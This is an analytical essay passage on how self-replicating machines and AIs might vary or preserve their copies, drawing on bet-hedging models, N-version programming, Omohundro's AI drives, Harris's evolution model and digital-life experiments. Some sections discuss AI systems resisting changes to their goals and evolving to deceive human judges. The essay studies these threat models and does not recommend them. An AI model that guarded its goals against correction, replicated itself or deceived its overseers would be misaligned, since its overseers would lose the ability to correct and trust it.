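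Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that an institution could more likely than not eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to eliminate. They assume that it faces no serious competitors, so it has time for slow decisions and elaborate supervision. Replicators that compete for territory may not. The three authors also think that an institution with complex goals would do best to interpret them in one place and have everyone else follow that interpretation, because separate interpreters might gradually come to hold different values. But probes 1,000 light years from home would wait 2,000 years for an answer, so they would have to rely on their own copies of the central interpreter. These copies would start out identical but receive different evidence at each star.

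## The view that an intelligent replicator would vary its copies on purpose

Probes may come to differ even if their builder wants them to stay the same, but an intelligent replicator might prefer them to differ. If one of its offspring is going to a hot planet and another to a frozen moon, it has little reason to build them alike. If all of them share one design, a single weakness could also destroy every copy. The consequences depend on what the replicator varies and whether its offspring pass the differences on to their own copies.

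### What a replicator can vary

In von Neumann's scheme the constructor and the copier work separately, so a parent can build one machine and attach the description of another. Freitas and Merkle call this replication with diversification. The constructor follows its instructions whatever their purpose, so the same parent can build machines that copy themselves, build something else, or do neither.

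A parent might build a variant with a better drill. If it attaches the variant's description, all later generations get the better drill. If it attaches its own description, the variant has the better drill but its offspring get the parent's original one. If it attaches no description, the variant has no offspring. The replicator therefore controls which of its deliberate changes are inherited, but it has no such control over a copy error it has not detected.

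Copies with identical code can also behave differently, because they sense different things or draw different random numbers. This is the mildest kind of variation, since each copy's offspring start again with the same range of behaviour. Heritable capabilities, such as the drill or a new method of planning, can accumulate over generations. Heritable goals are the most dangerous to vary, because a copy with different goals may use its abilities against its maker.

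A replicator might vary its copies for four reasons: to suit local conditions it already knows about, to search for better designs, to protect against conditions it cannot predict, and to protect against a flaw that all its copies would otherwise share. To search for a better furnace, for example, it could build 100 trial furnaces. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being an improvement, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is. The replicator can build the trial furnaces without descriptions, so that the failures leave no offspring, and then add the best design to the description it gives to later copies. Copy errors also produce new designs, but nobody tests those before they are built into a machine that can reproduce.

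### Hedging against unknown conditions

In a simple model, a population of self-replicating machines lives through a series of periods, each equally likely to be dusty or clear. All the machines face the same weather. Each machine is suited to one kind of weather and wears out after one period. If the weather suits it, it leaves 3 offspring. If not, it leaves 0.2 on average, because only one machine in five manages to build a successor.

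A population of dust machines triples in a dusty period and shrinks to a fifth in a clear one. One period of each multiplies it by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so its typical growth per period is

√(3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.77

A population of a million machines shrinks to about 6,000 after 20 periods, ten of each kind, and a typical population has one machine left after about 54. The average over all possible histories still grows by a factor of 1.6 per period, because a few long runs of dusty weather produce enormous populations. The chance that the population is larger than when it started falls from 25 per cent after 20 periods to about 3 per cent after 100.

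An even mix of dust machines and clear-weather machines does much better. Whatever the weather, half of them leave 3 offspring and half leave 0.2, so the population grows by

½ × 3 + ½ × 0.2 = 1.6

in every period, and a million machines become 12 billion after 20 periods. But this works only if the replicators restore the even mix each time. If dust machines build only dust machines, and clear-weather machines only their own kind, a dusty period followed by a clear one multiplies each type by 0.6. Both lines then die out, just as a uniform population would.

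The easiest way to restore the mix is to give every machine the same code and let it pick its type at random. *The fitness value of information* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2018) models biological hedging in the same way, with a single genotype whose members each develop into one of two types with a fixed probability. Among 1,000 machines that each toss a coin, the share of dust machines will usually be between 47 and 53 per cent, so the population still grows by a factor of between 1.5 and 1.7 per period. Hedging therefore needs no heritable difference between the copies, and in this example heritable types would ruin it.

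With these numbers, Bergstrom and Lachmann's formula implies that hedging is the better strategy whenever the probability of dust, p, is between 1/16 and 15/16. The best share of dust machines is then (16p − 1)/14. If three periods in four are dusty, 79 per cent of the machines should be dust machines. The population then grows by a factor of about 1.82 per period, against 1.52 if all the machines are dust machines, but the average number of offspring per machine falls from 2.3 to 2.0. In the strict biological sense, a strategy is bet-hedging only if it gives up some average success for less variable success. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* criticises many authors for using the term for any variation they observe. Desert plants are a standard example of bet-hedging, according to *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive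 immune systems*. Seeds of the same plant may wait for days, months or years before they germinate, so one drought doesn't kill them all.

Hedging is valuable here because all the machines face the same weather. If each machine's weather were independent of the others', about half of a uniform population would match its surroundings in every period, and the population would grow by a factor of 1.6 without any variety. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) likewise point out in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* that a population survives much better if its members disperse to places with different histories. A replicator could therefore spread identical copies widely instead of varying them, unless the copies would meet the same danger everywhere.

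Okabe and colleagues also show that the typical growth rate does not always determine which population is more likely to survive for a limited time. They simulated populations that all had a typical growth rate of 0.95 and so were bound to die out. Those with more variable growth were more likely to last 100 generations. A replicator whose copies are already dying out may therefore do better to make their growth more variable instead of less.

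### Sensing, and when heritable differences help

If the machines could sense the coming weather and choose their type accordingly, all of them would match it and the population would triple every period. A perfect sensor would be worth building even if doing so reduced offspring by up to 47 per cent. An imperfect sensor also helps. With a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, the population grows by a factor of 1.75 per period if every machine follows the forecast, and by 1.94 if 84 per cent follow it and the rest do the opposite.

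Bergstrom and Lachmann found exactly how much a forecast helps in the simplest case, where a mismatched copy leaves no offspring. The forecast raises the logarithm of the growth rate by the mutual information between the forecast and the environment, which measures how much the forecast reduces uncertainty about the environment. If two environments are equally likely, a perfect forecast provides one bit of information, which doubles the growth rate. This gain doesn't depend on how many offspring a matched copy leaves.

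*Evolutionary dynamics of competing phenotype-structured populations in periodically fluctuating environments* explains that sensing works best for regular changes that leave enough time to respond, while hedging suits irregular ones. A probe that has to fix its design before a journey of 10,000 years cannot sense the conditions it will find on arrival, but one that carries a small factory may be able to observe them before settling on a design.

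Heritable differences become useful when conditions last. If the weather changes only once every ten periods, and each offspring keeps its parent's type nine times out of ten, the population grows by a factor of about 2.2 per period. Coin-tossing machines grow by a factor of only 1.6, because half of them are the wrong type for the weather even after it has stayed the same for nine periods. A parent that has left many offspring probably suited recent conditions, so its type is a crude forecast of the conditions its offspring will face. But this requires only one inherited setting, and the rest of the code can stay the same.

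Copies with identical code can also vary only among the types that the code already contains. Later generations can build on a new and better design only if it becomes heritable. And choosing randomly between two types does not protect against a fatal bug in the shared code if both types run it.

### A flaw that every copy shares

Engineers have tried to protect critical systems from shared bugs through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program independently and the system uses the majority result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that the cost of writing a program several times used to limit interest mostly to safety-critical work, and that language models have now made extra versions cheap. The method helps most if different programmers make different mistakes.

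Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th version that had already passed several million tests.

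Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1 per cent of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed together. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

Variety still gave some protection, which can be calculated from their counts. A single version failed in about 700 cases per million on average. A majority of three versions chosen at random would have failed in about 37, compared with about one if the versions had failed independently. Voting among three versions would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19, instead of more than 600.

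About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Shared faults occurred across both universities, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places.

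The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson complained that these critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that testing cannot establish independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, and that other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

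If a replicator wrote several versions of its own code, they would probably share even more faults, since they would all have the same author. Instead of leaving variety to chance, Knight and Leveson suggest following hardware engineers, who look for ways redundant parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. A replicator could do the same, but only for weaknesses it suspects. Its versions would have heritable differences in their code but the same purpose, so a mistake in the purpose would remain in every version.

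### Why it would protect its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the best-known reason for an intelligent machine not to vary its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

An AI considering a change to itself predicts what will happen with and without the change, and judges both futures by its current goals. A chess-playing robot that acquired a taste for checkers would play less chess, so the robot would now judge that change to be bad. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books and then acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. More efficient algorithms, by contrast, help with almost any goal.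 He therefore expects AIs to improve their methods eagerly but to examine each change carefully in case it alters their goals.

In the weather example, building both types was a hedge because every surviving machine counted towards the same total. A paperclip maker that gives half its copies the goal of making staples is giving away half its resources rather than hedging, since staples are worth nothing to it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro says that a system might protect itself by making copies in different places or building other agents to act for it, but these copies and agents would promote the system's own goals.

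A copy with different goals may also become a competitor. If those goals let it multiply faster than the other copies, the original replicator will have deliberately created the kind of variant that error correction is designed to stop.

The argument assumes that the agent judges changes by its present goals and can foresee their effects. Omohundro also admits exceptions. A system might have a goal that refers to itself, such as wanting its own stored goal to have the value zero. It might delete parts of a very large set of goals to save storage, if it expected never to need them. It might also adopt a desire for revenge, even if revenge would harm it, and let an enemy see that the desire was real in order to deter an attack. He later added that a system facing defeat might accept partly altered goals to avoid destruction.

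Deterrence matters most for a population of replicators, because it could be worthwhile among agents with ordinary goals. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote a paper on such cases with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Häggström (2020) says the theory needs careful scrutiny when an AI has to interact with other agents. For instance, an AI that expected blackmail might make itself hate giving in. A replicator could similarly build a few guards that want revenge and leave its other copies unchanged. But the guards would still want revenge after the danger had passed, and might then act against the replicator's interests.

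### Fixed goals and variable methods

The obvious compromise is to keep the goal the same in every copy and vary everything else. Such a replicator could hedge, adapt to local conditions and search for better designs, and it would judge all the results by the same standard. It would need to separate its goals from its methods, which may not be possible for every kind of mind.

But a fixed core is also a shared weakness. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the core contains a fatal flaw, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that every copy fails, however many there are. An enemy who found a way to exploit the core could also use it against every copy. Writing several versions of the core's software independently would reduce this risk, though given Knight and Leveson's results, perhaps by much less than if their failures were independent. It would not help if the software worked correctly but the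 goal itself led to disaster.

A paperclip maker doesn't benefit from the survival of staple makers, so Omohundro's argument holds even though varying the goal would make it more likely that some descendants survive. The case for varying the goal is stronger when a replicator is unsure what its goal requires. If its instruction is to serve people's interests, and two interpretations seem equally likely, it could give each one to half of its copies. This guarantees that half of them are right, whereas giving them all the same interpretation makes it equally likely that all are right or all are wrong. The replicator should prefer to split them if half of the possible benefit is worth more than an even chance of all of it. It would then be accepting conflicting goals among its copies to avoid total failure.

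Critics of a fixed core can also say that it slows growth, since it rules out designs that would multiply faster by neglecting the goal. Shulman's proposal to postpone the goal makes the slowdown very small, but even a small one compounds over many generations. If lines that keep the goal multiply by 1.99 each generation and lines without it multiply by 2, the goal-free lines gain 13 per cent on the others in 24 generations and about 150-fold in 1,000. The compromise therefore has little effect on a short expansion, but in a very long competition it depends on preventing goal-free lines from starting.

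### A model of AIs that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to machines that redesign themselves. In the model, each AI designs its successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants.

Let yₙ(t) be the amount of program n in generation t, and fₙ its fitness. Let Qₙₘ be the probability that program m produces program n when it designs a successor. The next generation then contains

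yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

of program n, where the sum covers every possible parent m. If F is a matrix with the fitnesses on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and A = QF, the whole population after t generations is

y(t) = Aᵗ y(0)

Dividing each amount by the total gives each program's share of the population.

The same equations describe evolution by random mutation, but with a very different Q. DNA mutations are small and roughly reversible, so with a finite number of genotypes a biological population normally settles into a stable mix. The fittest type need not be the most common in this mix. In one version of the biological model, with ten traits, a design with a fitness of 3 can lose to one with a fitness of 2 if the second tolerates mutations ten times as large. After allowing for mutations, the first grows by about 1.82 per generation and the second by 1.90.

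A self-designing AI may produce a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore replaces reversible mutation with an endless tree of possible programs, in which every design leads to new ones and none recurs. The population never settles into a fixed mix of programs. Its fitness does not have to rise, and can fall towards zero if every AI designs a slightly worse successor.

In the long run, a program's success depends on how well its descendants perform, so a program can lose to a less fit one that designs better successors. Harris measures this success by the lineage exponent, which is the long-run geometric mean of the average fitness in each generation of descendants. For example, suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but designs only successors with a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1.5 and designs successors as good as itself. The first line is ahead after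 one generation, with 3 units against 1.5, but the second is ahead after three, with 3.375 against 3. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 1.5.

Harris shows that fitness approaches the least upper bound on the fitness of reachable programs if two conditions hold. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, which he calls η-locking, is that each program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as its original and produces only further locked copies.

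The proof compares growth rates. Let η be 10 per cent and the highest reachable fitness 2, and consider the group of all locked copies with a fitness above 1.9. An unlocked program with a fitness above 1.9 adds at least a tenth of its offspring to this group, so it adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 offspring to the rest of the population. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less add at most 1.9. The rest of the population therefore grows by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. At least one locked line grows faster than that, so the group eventually takes over. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2.

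Exact copying is thus essential to the most reassuring result about AIs that redesign themselves. Locked copies keep what earlier designs achieved while other programs explore. If each program only has to produce some descendants at least as fit as itself, average fitness can still fluctuate forever. Even locking may not be enough if fitness has no upper limit, because each breakthrough might outgrow all earlier locked copies and yet produce mostly useless successors.

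High fitness is not the same as usefulness to people. Harris considers the case in which people reward both real capability and the ability to deceive them, so that

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

If the two evolve independently and both of his conditions hold, the population approaches the maximum of each. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. An AI might still score well without doing what the test was meant to measure, but it would gain nothing from deceiving human judges. A good average may not be enough, because a single bad program might cause a catastrophe even if it is a negligible share of the population.

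The result about deception depends on the two contributions being independent and adding up. If learning to deceive took resources away from learning to do the job, the fittest program might contain little deception. The model also gives each program a fixed fitness, so it doesn't cover changing conditions like those in the weather example, where hedging is useful. It tracks proportions and leaves out the chance that a rare locked line dies out early.

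Harris acknowledges other simplifications. His programs do not communicate, form coalitions or merge their code, and they do not change how they design successors in response to other AIs or people's actions. An intelligent replicator would probably adapt its designs. If it noticed which of its successors received more computing power, it could design the next ones accordingly, without waiting for selection to remove the others.

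## What experiments with self-copying programs show

Since about 1990, researchers have run populations of self-copying programs inside simulated computers. The programs are tiny and have no goals, but researchers can set the error rate, follow thousands of generations and see which variants spread.

### Parasites in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. He started it with a single program of 80 instructions, which measures its own length, reserves an empty block of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and releases the copy to run on its own simulated processor. Once the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper makes room by deleting programs, mainly old ones and those whose instructions often fail. No program can overwrite another's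 block, but any program can read its neighbours' instructions and run them.

Ray introduced errors in three ways. Tierra flipped a random bit in memory about once every 10,000 instructions the programs ran. It also flipped a bit in the new copies once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between one in 31 and one in 12 of the original program's offspring had a copying error. Finally, instructions occasionally gave a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

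A single flipped bit could produce a parasite. The original program marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If an error turns the first pattern into the second, the program stops measuring its length there, at 45 instructions, and copies only those, which leaves out the copying routine. The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but when they search for the pattern 1100, they may find it in a neighbour a few hundred instructions away and run the neighbour's copying routine. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took well under an hour on Ray's laptop.

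Parasites failed to reproduce when hosts were scarce, so the two populations rose and fell in cycles. In some runs, programs of 79 instructions became dominant, and some of these resisted parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two resistant programs, its descendants soon died out. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame the resistance, although 14 others of the same length could not. "Hyper-parasites" also appeared, one of which differed from the original program in 19 instructions. When a parasite ran this hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control of the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite.

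Copy errors therefore quickly led to selection in Tierra. The first parasites also support the argument that one breakage can have important results, since the error that produced them removed an ability and they still spread. The University of Delaware Messenger, a magazine from Ray's university, reported that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the original, a far larger advantage than the one part in 100 million gained by Yudkowsky's faulty nanodevice.

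But Ray had designed Tierra's language so that programs could survive errors. It has only 32 instructions, none of which contains a number, and programs find each other's parts by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses. He considered ordinary machine code too brittle to evolve much, because almost any random change stops a program from working. Tierra is good evidence of what happens when many errors leave a program working, but not of how often errors would do so in other software.

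### Eigen's error threshold

Eigen's error threshold sets a limit on how long a program can be at a given error rate. Suppose that the fittest type leaves s copies for every one that its competitors leave. If its description has L symbols and each goes wrong with probability u, a copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)ᴸ. The fittest type persists if

s(1 − u)ᴸ > 1

For long descriptions, u must therefore be less than about (ln s)/L. With s = 2 and 80 instructions, u must stay below about 0.009, or one error in 116 instructions. Tierra's copying error rate was between 9 and 22 times lower. With s = 2 and 10¹³ bits, u must stay below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one error in 14 trillion bits. Because the limit grows only with the logarithm of s, even a type that left 1,000 times as many copies as its competitors could tolerate only ten times as many errors as one with s = 2.

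The formula also roughly explains two extinctions in Tierra. In long runs, Ray kept the error rate constant while the programs grew. Two communities died out shortly after their most common programs grew from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray suggested that the programs had "melted", because at that length hardly any could copy themselves accurately. With s = 2, the formula gives a maximum length of about 690 to 1,730 instructions for Tierra's copy error rates. The close match is partly luck, since s is a guess and the calculation leaves out Tierra's other two sources of error.

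This version of the formula is too strict because it treats every symbol as essential. If changing an unused symbol makes no difference, L should count only the symbols that matter. If one bit in 10,000 matters in a description of 10¹³ bits, the limit on u rises from 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unprotected rate of 10⁻⁸ assumed earlier would then exceed the limit by a factor of 14, instead of about 140,000. A majority vote among three copies of each bit would bring the error rate below even the stricter limit.

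Some changes to working symbols are harmless too, because different instructions can do the same job. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* calls such groups of equally fit variants neutral networks, and notes that their members withstand mutation better than isolated types do. A population above the formula's threshold may also lose its fittest type without dying out, and continue as a collection of less fit variants.

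### Survival of the flattest

This can give slower programs an advantage. In Avida, a later system that resembles Tierra, each program has private memory and earns extra processor time by performing logical operations on numbers. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (Wilke, Wang and colleagues, 2001) used Avida to evolve two populations from each of 40 ancestors in the same environment, one with four times the error rate of the other.

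The researchers then made programs from the two kinds of population compete at a range of error rates. The programs that had evolved with fewer errors copied themselves faster, and the others tolerated errors better. According to *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, which re-examined the experiment, the slower program always won once the error rate was high enough.

The name "survival of the flattest" comes from a picture in which height represents fitness and each step sideways is a mutation. A fast but fragile program is on a narrow peak, where most steps lead sharply down, while a slower, more tolerant program is on a low plateau.

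Suppose a fast program has 80 essential instructions and makes six copies of itself, while a slow one has 40 and makes four. If any error in an essential instruction is fatal, the two programs leave the following numbers of working copies.

| Error rate per instruction | Fast program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 per cent | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 per cent | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 per cent | 1.2 | 1.8 |

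The slow program wins above 1 per cent, even though the fast one could still sustain itself at 2 per cent if it had no competitor. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*, connect this with Eigen's threshold. In their simplified model, the threshold is the error rate at which the fittest type loses its advantage over its own mutants, so crossing it resembles losing to a more tolerant competitor. (In their title, "error catastrophe" means crossing Eigen's threshold, and has nothing to do with imprecise machinery.)

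*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a similar effect in neural networks that copied themselves at a high mutation rate. Over time, fatal mutations became rarer, and harmless or slightly harmful ones became more common.

This kind of selection is unlikely to matter for replicators with good error correction, because speed decides the outcome when errors are rare. It matters more for those without error correction, and could make them harder to control. High error rates favour programs that keep working after small changes, so selection would reduce the brittleness that Yudkowsky expected of human-designed machines, and more later variants would survive.

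### Whether selection raises or lowers error rates

Error rates can also evolve. One conjecture in online discussions is that replicators will keep a substantial mutation rate even when they could copy themselves almost perfectly. The argument is that a replicator's parts have partly conflicting interests, and each part benefits if the others can change. On this view, even a tiny mutation rate should tend to rise towards a stable optimum for the environment.

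Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested whether selection finds the best mutation rate in Avida. They started each population with 3,600 identical programs of 100 instructions and ran it for about 15,000 generations. In the first experiment, they compared 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per copy. The populations adapted best at about 4.64 mutations per copy, a rate at which fewer than one copy in 100 was exact.

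This is nearly seven times the limit that Eigen's formula gives if s is 2 and all 100 instructions are essential. Either the fittest programs had a more than 100-fold advantage, or many of the mutations did little harm.

Clune and colleagues then let each program inherit its parent's mutation rate, with small random changes. Populations that started at 0.001 mutations per copy raised their rate for a while, but stayed more than 100 times below the best fixed rate. In populations that started at 10, the rate fell past the best fixed rate and continued to drop. In the long run, programs at the best fixed rate typically became about 3 × 10¹⁴ times fitter than their ancestor, while the gain with evolving rates was about 40,000-fold for populations that started high and 17-fold for those that started low. Gains could be so large because each new logical operation doubled a program's speed.

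Selection lowered the mutation rate because errors do harm immediately, while useful mutations may take many generations to appear. In direct contests, programs that never mutated eliminated otherwise identical programs with the best long-term mutation rate, even though the winners could no longer adapt. This happened in all 50 trials, each time in fewer than 40 generations.

In a simplified version of Avida, populations evolved nearly the best mutation rate when every step towards a better design was an improvement, or when they had to pass through only a few worse designs on the way. When they had to pass through many worse designs, they evolved rates far below the best. A low rate also made populations less likely to ever get past the worse designs, which gave still lower rates another opportunity to spread.

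This is evidence against a general tendency for mutation rates to rise to a useful level. It doesn't refute the conjecture, because the experiment did not model conflicts between a program's parts. It also doesn't show that rates fall to zero, because each change multiplied or divided the inherited rate and so could never bring it to zero. Clune and colleagues expect higher error rates to evolve if accurate copying takes extra resources, as it may for physical replicators. An intelligent replicator could avoid the trade-off by testing new designs separately, as with the trial furnaces.

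In viruses, selection can improve copying accuracy when errors become a serious burden. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* cites experiments in which poliovirus evolved more accurate copying when exposed to a drug that increases its mutation rate.

But selection may not be able to make copying perfect. In a population of N individuals, chance largely determines the fate of a variant whose advantage is smaller than about 1/N. If one copy in a million contains a harmful error, a variant that never made errors would leave only a millionth more undamaged offspring, too few for selection to favour it reliably among 3,600 programs. Random changes are also more likely to damage copying machinery than to improve it. Accuracy therefore stops improving, or declines, at the point where further errors would reduce undamaged offspring by a fraction of about 1/N. Biologists call this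 limit the drift barrier.

Experiments in Avida show how weak selection can become in very small populations. In *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016), 47 of 100 populations of ten programs died out within 250,000 generations, compared with one of 100 populations of 20 and none with 30 or more. Programs in the populations that died out had grown long and accumulated harmful mutations until none of their offspring could survive.

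Some people argue that error-correcting codes would not remove the drift barrier. If a code made copying nearly perfect, selection would no longer preserve the accuracy of the rest of the machinery. That machinery would get worse until the error rate after correction had risen to about 1/N.

This argument leaves out how long the decline would take. If N programs each pass on an undetected change with probability m per copy, about N × m such changes arise per generation. In a population of constant size, a change with no effect on reproduction has one chance in N of taking over, so on average m changes take over per generation, however large the population is. With the five-fold voting described earlier, m was one in 100 billion. If every program copied itself once an hour, one change would take over about every 11 million years, and it might not affect the copying machinery at all. A change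 that weakened the correction would let later errors through more often, but the programs could also compare themselves with a protected reference copy. The drift barrier limits what natural selection can maintain, so it constrains a replicator that deliberately checks itself much less.

### Replicators from random programs

Ray wrote his first replicator by hand, and Avida's experimenters also start with a program that can copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether replicators would appear without such a program. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 characters. Only ten of the 256 possible characters are instructions in their language, an extension of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. In each round, the computer joins random pairs of strings, runs each pair as one program that can rewrite itself,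 and cuts it in half again, without rewarding any particular behaviour.

Replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs with a background mutation rate of 0.024 per cent, and about as often with no background mutation. When runs lasted only 128 rounds, replicators took over in three of 1,000, so the random starting strings rarely explain a takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

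Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, revised part of this conclusion. The earlier experiments detected replicators only after they had taken over. The new ones used a test that runs a program through five rounds of copying and checks whether its offspring still match. When programs interacted, it took an average of five million tested programs to find a replicator. Purely random strings took 29 million. But if half the characters were instructions or a value that helps a program copy to the right place, random sampling took only 94,000, about a fiftieth as many as interaction. (The paper puts the advantage at about 25-fold, apparently because it counts interactions, each of which produces two programs to test.)

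Replicators still could not spread without interaction, because a string can overwrite another only when the two run together. When Knierim and colleagues also stopped programs from assembling longer strings out of pieces that had not been copied together before, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

People would presumably build the first self-replicating AI, so how variants spread matters more than how the first replicator originates. The 2024 experiments did not always end with a single design. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a version of the language Forth on a two-dimensional grid, several slightly different replicators were still competing after 20,000 steps.

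Whether self-copying programs emerge depends greatly on the programming language. In the soup of Forth programs, where a single character could copy itself, replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared in billions of executions, although hand-written ones spread easily. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. A particular 25-byte string appears by chance about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. Other strings might also work, but the result fits Ray's view that random changes rarely produce anything useful in an unsuitable language.

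### Where the errors came from

In Tierra and Avida, the experimenters supplied the errors. *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations* (2015), for example, ran Avida at six mutation rates from 0.0025 to 0.1. The programs could not decide to compare their offspring with a reference copy or add an error-correcting code. Even in the experiment by Clune and colleagues, where the mutation rate could evolve, no program could foresee the effects of a lower rate and choose it.

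Some differences arose without these imposed errors. Ray found that parasites move pieces of code between programs, probably because they cannot distinguish living programs from dead or unfinished ones. Once a community was complex enough, this could keep evolution going without any bit flips. To stop evolution completely, he had to set the mutation rates to zero and also require every program to produce exact copies. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) reports that some programs in Avida contain instructions that write code into the wrong place in their offspring. These programs produce the same altered offspring every time, without any random error. This resembles deliberate variation, but nothing in the program evaluates or intends the change.

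An AI that copied its files between ordinary computers would face far fewer copy errors than the programs in these experiments, and it could verify each copy before starting it. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI's descendants would inherit accidental changes. They are better evidence of what could happen if changes got past the checks and the altered copies still worked and competed for the same resources.

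Tierra's parasites also suggest a risk for copies that share computers. An error that removes an essential ability is usually fatal, but the altered copy may survive if it can use its neighbours' version of that ability. For instance, an AI copy that lost the ability to obtain computing time might keep running on time that other copies had obtained. Ray's programs could not write to each other's memory, but parasites still arose because the programs could run each other's code. Isolating the copies more completely would remove this opportunity but make it harder for them to cooperate.

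### Warriors written by a language model

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a simulated memory, and the aim is to make the other programs crash. Some warriors write instructions throughout the memory that stop any program that runs them, and others copy themselves to many places. Ray thought such programs were unlikely to evolve. Counting the same instruction with different numbers attached as different instructions, he estimated that Core War's language had about 10¹¹ instructions, compared with Tierra's 32.

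In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make the changes. They gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, a short manual for the language and asked it to write warriors and then improve them. A selection routine grouped the warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best in each group. Earlier researchers had evolved warriors through random changes, but mostly in small memories. Kumar and colleagues note that a language model's prior knowledge can speed up the search by orders of magnitude, since most random changes produce programs that don't work.

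They first ran 1,000 steps of this process against each of 294 warriors written by people. Without selection, a single warrior from the model beat 1.7 per cent of them on average, and the best of eight attempts against each opponent beat 22.1 per cent. With selection, 96.3 per cent of the human-written warriors lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But an evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent of them on average, because each had specialised in one opponent.

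In a second experiment, each new warrior fought the winners of earlier rounds. Over 96 runs, the warriors became better at fighting human-written opponents they had never faced. Their performance against different opponents also became more similar from one run to another, while their code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and if the fitted trend held, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

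These warriors are closer than Tierra's programs to what an intelligent replicator might produce, because a language model wrote changes meant to improve them. They show that programs with brittle code can still evolve if something intelligent writes the changes. But the language model was not copying itself, and the warriors did not design their own successors. The researchers' selection routine selected which ones to keep.

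A replicator that deliberately let its copies vary would have to test how they behaved, because a checksum can detect only that their code has changed. In the experiment, warriors with different code could behave alike, and a small change in the code could reverse the result of a battle. Kumar and colleagues used a warrior's code alone to predict how many human-written opponents it would beat or tie with, and could explain about 46 per cent of the variation.

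## What today's AI systems pass on to their copies

Today's AI systems seldom copy themselves, but people copy and adapt them all the time. A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights file can duplicate it exactly, which preserves everything. They can also compress it, train it further, or use the model's output to train another model. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also leave notes for later agents, though rewritten notes preserve less than any of the other methods.

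### Exact copies

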